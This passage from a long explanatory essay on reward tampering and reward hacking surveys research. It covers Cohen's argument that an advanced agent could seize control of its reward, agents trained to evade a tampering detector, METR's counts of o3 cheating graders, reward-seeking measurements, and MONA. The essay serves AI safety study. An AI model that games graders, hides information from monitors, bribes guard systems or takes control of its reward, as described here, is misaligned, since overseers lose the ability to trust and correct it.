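| Trained on true rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

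The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement over standard training came from approval and the short horizon, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The approval agents without decoupling collected apples until they happened to come across a block, threw it for a high reading, and went back to the apples.

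When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a previously unseen standard agent, it caught every episode in which that agent tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These are small experiments from 2020, with two training runs per agent. The simulated supervisor's approval came from a network already trained on the task with the true rewards, so it reflected the long-term value of every action. A human supervisor often wouldn't know these values, and would also have to judge actions the agent never took.

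### What later researchers did with these ideas

*MONA* (2025) keeps the short horizon and the far-sighted overseer. Its main claim is that designers can choose how much of an agent's foresight comes from optimisation and how much from the overseer's approval. The more that comes from approval, the less reason the agent has to learn opaque plans that earn reward only after several steps. The agent may still exploit errors that earn reward in one step, which *MONA* treats as the easier problem. The agents that threw a block whenever they happened to meet one are an example.

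The idea of having an agent judge the future by its present reward function went untested in practice for longer. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applied it to single experiences. When an agent observes an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by the original agent's current estimate of value, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

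The filter was tested on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner learns to use the switch. The agent with the filter kept gathering diamonds and did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were similar in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs for each. If the agent's estimates are never off by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, but ε is not guaranteed to be small.

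The method also requires the agent to start with experience that contains no hacking. In the gridworlds, this experience came from copies of the world with the exploit removed. In one gridworld, where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, Opryshko and colleagues also gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. They note that reward hacking also affects language models, but they didn't test the method on any.

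Their agent had learned to value diamonds before it encountered the switch, so its current values were worth preserving. The agent in the 2021 grid starts by valuing rocks. If it applied the same test to what it learned from visiting the user, the copy that had learned to gather diamonds would score lower, and the program would discard the correction.

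## A box whose displayed number is the reward

Opryshko and colleagues' filter depended on early experience that contained no tampering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even plenty of such experience won't teach an agent what its reward stands for, because the experience fits two accounts of the reward equally well.

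The thought experiment assumes away the problem of saying what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes the number to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. The number on the box is the target, and the number the agent receives is the signal. The agent has no ready-made model of the world, so it must learn from experience what raises its reward.

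When the agent looks back over its past rewards, it can explain them in two ways:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number in front of the camera.

Cohen calls the first account "distal", because it places the source of reward far from the agent's own computations, and the second "proximal". If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both accounts predict every past reward exactly.

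In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea asked Cohen about instead telling the agent in words to make the world better. He answered that an agent picks its actions with a program, and nobody has shown convincingly where in that program such an instruction would go, though he doesn't think it impossible. He also described how ChatGPT's developers trained it partly on ratings of its text, which are another signal.

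### What a card is worth

The agent has a reason to find out which hypothesis is right. Suppose 100 steps remain, the box shows 0.6 as long as the agent keeps working, and the agent assigns 90% probability to the box hypothesis and 10% to the camera hypothesis. If it keeps working, it expects 60 points under either hypothesis. It could instead write a 1 on a card and hold the card in front of the camera for one step.

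If the camera hypothesis is true, the card earns 1 immediately, and the agent can leave it there and collect 100 points instead of 60. If the box hypothesis is true, the card does nothing, and the agent takes it down and goes back to work, having lost at most one step's reward.

expected gain = 0.1 × 40 = 4

expected cost ≤ 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

The agent holds up the card even though it considers the box hypothesis nine times as likely as the camera hypothesis. If N steps remain and the camera hypothesis has probability p, the test is worth running when p × 0.4N > (1 − p) × 0.6.

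| Steps remaining | Smallest probability for the camera hypothesis at which the test pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% |

The reward really does reach the agent through the camera, so a reward of 1 arrives while the box still shows 0.6. The box hypothesis gave that no chance of happening, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(camera | reward of 1) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 1.

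This is sound learning by the standards applied to the child and its parents. The wiring determined the answer before the agent picked up the card, so the agent could not steer the result towards an easier goal. But it has discovered a fact about the signal, and the designers never wanted it to care about the signal.

Experiments can refute the box hypothesis, but they can't lead the agent back to it from the camera hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera. As Cohen and colleagues say of the camera hypothesis, "no observation can refute that". The agent could splice the cable and learn that the reward is really the number on the wire, but this would take it even further from the box. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming" for such behaviour, since it suggests that a more careful reward would have prevented it, when the behaviour can arise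 even if the box is always right.

### From a card to a fortress

The danger comes from an agent trying to keep the card in front of the camera, not from the card itself. Cohen and Hutter explain why in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. The agent keeps trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever, and asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all interfere. More energy can always provide a little more protection, so the agent competes with people for all available energy. Cohen adds in the interview that the agent would act even to cut its risk of losing full reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, because it values only reward.

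The podcast's hosts wondered why the agent wouldn't do something easier, such as overwriting the memory cell in its own computer that stores the reward. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the agent off. It would have to stop them from doing that, so it would still need to take over.

The risk of being switched off, which this reply relies on, also applies to using the card. In the example above, suppose there is a 6% chance that someone sees the card and switches the agent off straight after the test. The agent then gets 60 points by working and an average of about 59.7 by using the card, so working is slightly better. An agent that can't defend the camera may therefore leave it alone for years, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a stronger agent would do.

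### Six assumptions

In Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind this conclusion. In outline, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
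4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward, and it is likely to find them.
6. It can beat a less capable opponent at any contest that it is possible to win.

It seems safe to assume that an agent with varied work forms hypotheses. Cohen imagines one that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to guess what earns points and test those guesses. A program trained for one narrow job doesn't need to do this. Rational planning also seems likely. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan rationally in the relevant sense, but he had to do so deliberately, and he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that do.

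Testing may be riskier for the agent than it looks. The test itself might take only one of the agent's million remaining steps, but being switched off for it would lose the agent all the rest. However long the horizon, an agent that gives the camera hypothesis a 10% probability should accept only about a 6% risk of being switched off for testing it. Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little reward, which here must mean one that people don't notice or can't punish.

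The argument depends most on the assumption about initial plausibility. Cohen makes an exception for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler idea than "I am on a planet, where a computer simulates a chess game and sends me a reward when it evaluates the game as won". A rational chess program would never use a move to test which is true. But an agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras, computers and people can represent the camera hypothesis with almost no added complexity. This seems right as far as it goes, though it is an informal comparison of how complicated two ideas are, not a measurement of any system. If the agent were convinced of the box hypothesis, it would do exactly what the designers hoped, since raising the number on the box means improving the world. Cohen grants that it might still seek power to do that thoroughly.

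The last two assumptions make the agent's tampering a catastrophe rather than a nuisance. Without them, an agent may tape a card over the lens, but somebody will take it down. The assumption about contests is close to true by definition for a "sufficiently advanced" agent. Whether the agent has any route to lasting control depends on its surroundings, and Cohen thinks that good engineering could close off every such route. He also thinks it plausible, though not particularly likely, that such advanced agents are another 80 years away.

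### Replies to the argument

One host suggested that the designers hold up cards themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Suppose they do this by pressing a cancel button each time. Cohen replied that this training also fits a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis, that the reward is the number in front of the camera unless someone is pressing the button. An agent that tests this version and finds it true has a new reason to keep people away from the button.

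Cohen then conceded that each lesson of this kind complicates the camera hypothesis but not the box hypothesis. Enough of them might make the camera hypothesis so implausible that the agent never tests it, and he would like researchers to find out whether that is feasible. The argument depends heavily on how plausible the hypotheses are initially, so this looks like one of the better places to challenge it.

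An agent might also just settle on one hypothesis without testing. For example, a game character that has always found the star at the right-hand edge of the screen may keep running right after someone moves the star. Cohen expects advanced agents to grow out of this, because an agent that is certain of one of two ideas its past couldn't distinguish will do badly in new surroundings. That is persuasive about stars. It is less persuasive about the box, since an agent that is wrongly certain of the box hypothesis will lose no reward until something comes between the box and the camera. Training that never includes such a moment can't penalise the mistake. (The researcher Alex Turner goes further and doubts that training by reward produces agents that pursue reward at all, a dispute on which experiments with language models bear.)

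Other AI systems might stand guard over the agent, but Cohen thinks they would be easy to bribe. If the guards also want reward, the strongest agent can offer to set everyone's reward to the maximum forever, and they have no reason to refuse. He also distrusts a pair of agents with exactly opposed goals, which he compares to two people shooting at the same basket while everyone hopes that the balls collide every time. But the bribe works only on guards that meet the same assumptions. A guard that cares only about the next hour would gain little from a promise of permanent reward, and an ordinary alarm doesn't seek reward at all.

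### What would block it

Short horizons are the simplest remedy. With five steps left, the card's expected gain in the example falls to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, well below the possible loss of 0.54. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's reward. He warns, though, that if the agent can break the clock that ends the hour, designers should ask how long that would take.

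He would combine the short horizon with a sealed room. A human operator sits inside with the agent, reads its text on a screen and gives it rewards. The agent can learn from all earlier sessions but maximizes only the reward from the present one, which ends before the door opens. It might still flatter or mislead the operator, but it gains no reward from plans that take effect outside after the operator leaves. However, the agent can help the world only through what one person understands and takes out of the room.

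Another solution is to make the agent pessimistic. Such an agent considers many models that fit its past and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. In the example, continuing to work is worth 60 under both hypotheses. Holding up the card is worth 100 under one and 59.4 under the other, so the agent values it at 59.4 and keeps working. It still considers the camera hypothesis possible but won't risk acting on it, and the same caution will make it reject many new ideas that would have been good.

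Cohen and colleagues also discuss imitation learning, quantilising and inverse reinforcement learning, but have concerns about every remedy they list. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments could ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

### A diamond and two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) find the same ambiguity in a program that only has to answer questions, so the ambiguity does not depend on an agent that pursues reward.

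An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan whose footage they rate highest. Most plans are too complicated for people to follow. If one of them replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the predicted footage still looks perfect.

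To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They start with examples that people can label confidently, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any sabotage it attempts is obvious on camera.

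At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's model. It works out what a person who saw the predicted footage and the actions would believe, and reports that.

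| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond off | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and sticks a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

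Only the first three rows can appear in the training set with correct labels, because the people who write the labels would be fooled by the fourth. Labelling such cases anyway makes things worse, because training then favours the reporter that repeats human mistakes. If 10,000 labelled examples include five in which a fake fooled the labellers, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,995.

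More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system might fool every camera. They also think it's a bad sign if owners must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

### Better labels and cleverer simulators

The obvious fix is to train on examples where someone knows the truth but the footage doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues try three ways to build such a training set and find a counterexample to each. For the first two, they describe a new reporter that passes the training but later gives wrong answers. With the third, people may be unable to label the examples at all.

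In the first, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and labels the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer could check for all 100 and would fail only when the system uses a trick that no person would have thought of, perhaps one that depends on unfamiliar physics in the transistors.

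The second way is to teach people more, with AI assistants that speed up science. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), which extends the 2021 approach, describes related proposals in which AI systems help human graders or debate each other before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that such assistants work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The vault's predictor could then model things that people couldn't come to understand with a similar amount of computation, and a simulator of the best-informed human would still miss some tampering.

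Finally, people might adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. But that model might not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber", just as a complete list of particle positions has no entry for "theft". People could then predict the footage and still be unable to tell whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues apply a deliberately harsh standard, rejecting a proposal if they find even one plausible counterexample. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they do not claim that it would usually be the human simulator.

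### What breaks the tie

The result about data is exact. Let D be any set of observations from situations in which nobody has tampered with the signal, and suppose that the target and the signal agree in all of them. A hypothesis about the target and one about the signal then give D the same probability, which cancels when Bayes' rule compares them:

P(target | D) / P(signal | D) = P(target) / P(signal).

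The agent that gave the camera hypothesis 10% before its first clean observation will still give it 10% after a million. Two reporters that give identical answers on the training set have identical training errors, however large the set is. So no amount of untampered data can distinguish the signal from the target, and something other than that data must determine which one the learner chooses.

This barrier is weaker than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. Their rival accounts of a person agree in every possible situation, while the two reporters disagree as soon as someone swaps the diamond. A correctly labeled observation from that situation would separate them. Someone could open the vault and examine the diamond by hand, so that the label reaches the learner without passing through the camera, much like the decoupled feedback in the corrupted-reward model. This works only for the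 kinds of tampering that the inspection can detect, and designers have to assume that nothing has interfered with the inspector.

A separate inspection alone is not enough for the agent with the box. If the designers add the inspector's verdict to the reward, the agent can hypothesize that its reward is whatever arrives from the camera and the inspector together. The agent would also have to treat its rewards as evidence about something else, as Everitt and colleagues' direct learner does, and model how that evidence can go wrong.

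The other option is to give the learner a preference between explanations that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues conclude that their problem needs one, and Cohen's chess program has one by accident. The learner could naturally prefer the shorter program, though that won't always be the one that reports the truth. The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and the human simulator needs a model of how people interpret footage. If the predictor already represents diamonds and thieves much as people do, the dictionary is short and the translator should be the shorter program. But if the predictor uses concepts nobody recognises, the dictionary could be longer than the model of the human, and the learner would then choose the simulator.

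## Language models and the programs that grade them

Developers of language models face in practice the ambiguity that Cohen's box and the diamond vault illustrate. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Its developers then train it by reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can grade. For example, the model writes code, a grader runs it against tests, and the model earns reward if the tests pass. The target is working code, and the signal is the grader's score. The model can sometimes access the files that produce the score.

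This training might produce a model that pursues working code, one that pursues high scores, or one that pursues neither and just has habits that earned reward in the past. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner doubts that agents trained with rewards will seek reward, because of how rewards change a network. In policy-gradient training, a reward strengthens the computations that led to an action, which makes the network more likely to repeat that action in similar situations. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and carry it to bins. If the robot later learns what the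 button does, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training has never strengthened a thought about the button. A clever robot might even avoid pressing it, since the reward would train the robot to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

Turner thinks the usual objection, that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, would also lead to false conclusions. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it did not produce people who make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward.

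Some theorems guarantee that a learner finds the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it tries everything. For example, a person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to travel across the world to get it. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects that capable agents may too, though as a weaker, secondary motive. This view conflicts with the starting point of Cohen's argument, which assumes that an agent holding up a card to test where its reward comes from already chooses its actions by the reward it expects.

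Paul Christiano replied in the comments, agreeing that trained policies are probably not purely optimising anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, the rule "choose the actions that I expect to earn reward" will tend to outperform "try to complete the task", so training should favour it over time. Suppose 30 of 1,000 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that tries to write working code can pass 970, while a model that tries to pass the tests can pass all 1,000. Training on the faulty tasks therefore favours the second model. This effect disappears only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. He also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because human brains do a lot besides searching for reward.

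The dispute is largely about whether a network has any thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A robot trained from scratch probably has none, but a language model has been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner added a note in 2025 saying that he hadn't understood this in 2022, that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts, and that the question is an empirical one. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on LessWrong, describes an OpenAI model that reasoned explicitly about reward just before alignment training, the stage meant to make it behave well. The writer had not expected that models of that level could find such strategies so early.

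### Models that cheat and know it

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a good deal of cheating when it tested new models on software and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program, but its program found the correct answer in the grader's memory and returned it.

METR looked for such cases by inspecting unusually high scores on the RE-Bench tasks and having another model read the runs on HCAST, a larger set of tasks. People then reviewed the cases these searches flagged. o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs. It did so far more often on RE-Bench, according to counts METR published with the post.

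| RE-Bench task | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a numerical routine | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Build a system that solves programming-contest problems | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Make a script run faster | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| All RE-Bench runs counted | 39 of 128 | 30% |

The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which may have made cheating easier and given it the idea. METR mentions that the tasks may also be harder.

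Older cases of reward hacking looked like failures of understanding. The program that circled a lagoon in the boat-racing game had no concept of a race. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably judged its hacks to be fine. METR also tried adding different instructions to the script task, running each version 20 times. Asking the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference. The model still hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR concedes that o3 could probably recognize the story as contrived. METR knows of only one case of this kind of cheating among the people it paid to attempt its tasks, even though they earned more for higher scores.

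A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found hacking in 10 of 10 runs on one task. Clearer instructions again didn't help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation cut the number to 3 of 10. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that the model's behaviour depends on what kind of situation it infers it is in.

So o3 could often identify the intended target but did something else. This doesn't settle whether it was pursuing the score, because a habit would look much the same as a goal. METR's tests gave it no reward, so it must have learnt to cheat earlier. On the programming-contest task, the model often wrote code to read the answers as if they had been left available, when there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled it. The behaviour looks more like the reinforced habit Turner describes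 than a well-informed plan to get a high score.

Later models still cheat. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model on one standard set-up. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face that July, and METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

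### Reasoning about the grader

Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search it for mentions of the grader. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya track this reasoning over part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They count instances of "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. An example is reasoning about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its answer.

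Metagaming increased during training, both on tests of ability and on tests of alignment. On alignment tests, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in one environment metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives seem to matter. The model talked more and more about being evaluated as training went on when Schoen and Nitishinskaya told it that a high score would block its release, but not when they told it that a low score would.

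They then compared a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before safety training with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming, before safety training → released model | Misaligned actions, before safety training → released model |
|---|---|---|
| The model must alter records or face penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A high score will block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

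On a third test, where the task is to write an impossible piece of software, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the large drop on the records test came from the model learning to keep honest records for good reasons or learning not to mention the grader. They confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled from ordinary use.

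A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of whether it is trying to satisfy its grader, but a poor measure, because a model can reason about the grader without acting on that reasoning, or try to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

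### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that does what its users want and one that does what its grader rewards act identically as long as the two match. To measure reward-seeking, the researchers therefore made the model believe that they differ.

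The model was trained further on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts, that describe a world in which the grader's preference is real. The preference was not stated in the prompt because capable models tend to treat a preference stated there as part of a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so that the model has no behaviour to copy.

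Their early attempts with a single belief failed. A model that read that the grader likes a certain coding style sometimes concluded that users must like it too, and adopted it for their sake. The final method therefore sets the grader G against someone else, D, who might be the users or the developer's leadership:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which G prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and D prefers the alternative.
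2. Train another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and subtract:

gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

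They then applied it to copies of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, again before safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. It did so 9% of the time if the documents said the reverse. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. In terms of odds, swapping the beliefs multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by

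(0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68,

and the early checkpoint's by about 2. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to take the grader's side on neutral matters of style also rose on average during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

This is strong evidence against the idea that reward only instills habits, because a habit of finishing tasks wouldn't vanish when the model reads that the grader now favours honesty. It also supports Christiano's expectation that the tendency grows with training. But it doesn't show that the model pursues reward above everything else, as Cohen's agent does. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else, and it doesn't extend to behaviour outside the kinds of tasks they tested. The checkpoints also lacked the safety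 training that released models get. Some of the early checkpoint's results are odd too. Both sets of documents made it break fewer promises, perhaps because they all discuss honesty.

People who work closely with these models still disagree about what drives them. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong discussion, one view is that Claude Opus acts on an overpowering urge. The evidence offered is that it is almost impossible to get the model to act as if it were trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge. The opposing view is based on Højmark and colleagues' results. Both views could be right about different models, or about one model on different tasks.

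Learning to hack also seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. That version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that a second hacking model, built on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less. Redwood had also judged that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

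### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

A model that learns to cheat its grader may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment on separate tests clearly rose when models began to hack during training, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some similar tests on their o3 checkpoints and found no broad misbehaviour. Their results are still compatible with this, since the model had rarely succeeded in hacking during that part of its training.

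*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposed telling a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the idea as changing the training prompts so that they explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. The model then associates the behaviour with prompts of that kind, which it won't meet in ordinary use. Suppose a grader accepts any program that prints the expected answers. A model that just prints them is rewarded for deceiving its user if the prompt asked for a working program, but for following instructions if the prompt said that only passing the tests matters.

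In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiments, models whose prompts described hacking as aligned behaviour scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. This remedy limits the damage from a bad signal but doesn't bring the signal closer to the target, and the model still exploits the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as a partial fix that can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

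The experiments also used training on invented documents to try to achieve the same effect. After this training, the model was much more likely to affirm that hacking is compatible with being aligned. It maintained this position under hostile questioning and in debate, and it described its own hacks more favourably. But the belief did not prevent it from becoming misaligned when it learned to hack. A model's stated view of cheating is evidently a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it. Højmark and colleagues use the same technique, but in their experiments a shallow belief would normally make the measured gap smaller, so this weakness doesn't account for their result.

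Developers might instead use a monitor to detect hacks and penalise the model for each one. METR warns that this also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. It prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the grader and then repair them, though such repairs depend on somebody noticing the hack.

### Rewarding each step by approval

*MONA* presents a method meant to prevent some reward hacking that nobody notices. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to stop a model from using one step to set up a hack that earns reward at a later step. Like decoupled approval, their method relies on an overseer who judges actions in advance.

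In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action a_i that the model takes in state s_i so as to increase

r(s_i, a_i) + expected total of all later rewards.

MONA drops the later rewards and puts the overseer's judgement in their place:

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is any reward that the step earns immediately, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The training works as follows:

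1. The model takes a step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The overseer rates how useful the step looks, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to this rating and the immediate reward.
4. The model takes its next step, and nothing it earns there affects the training of the earlier one.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that the model has no incentive under this objective to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current rating, for example by making a bad step look promising to the person rating it.

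They tested the method on two tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and on a small gridworld. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards for each step, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes a program that must pass them. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and that the program then earns 1 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the correctness score alone, which is 1 in both cases, so the model has no reason to make the tests easier. In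 the experiment, models under ordinary training learned to write trivially easy tests and got high scores with programs that failed a separate set of good tests. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests but higher on the good ones. The result held over ten training runs with each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at first so that it had room to improve, which may have affected how it learned.

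In the loan task, the model rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through its tone. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without the nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

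The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped which strategies it tried. This fits Turner's view that rewards act on whatever a network already tends to do.

**Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole. Each move subtracts only 0.01 from the reward, so the second box is worth dozens of extra moves. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the overseer's ratings were less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead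 to do the task at all, but even with very noisy ratings there was some planning distance at which it did well without blocking the camera.

### What approval costs

The protection depends on the overseer judging a step by how good it looks, not by how it turns out. For the loans, Farquhar and colleagues tried an alternative in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each rewritten application, and the result served as the approval rating. The hack returned, with the model learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision. An overseer who hires more capable forecasters runs a similar risk, since the forecasters may notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and recommend approval without mentioning why.

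MONA's protection against hacks sacrifices some ability. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it badly, so a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. This is a real loss in Go, where the score is the target, but when the score is only a proxy, nobody can tell in advance whether a baffling move is a discovery or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA models to be capable of exceeding human performance, because people can recognise more good steps than they can think of. However, MONA models will almost by definition receive less reward than models under ordinary training. The experiments don't show how large the loss would be on long, realistic tasks, since the language models took only two steps in each experiment. Designers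 can recover some ability by counting rewards a few steps ahead, but this leaves more room for hacks.

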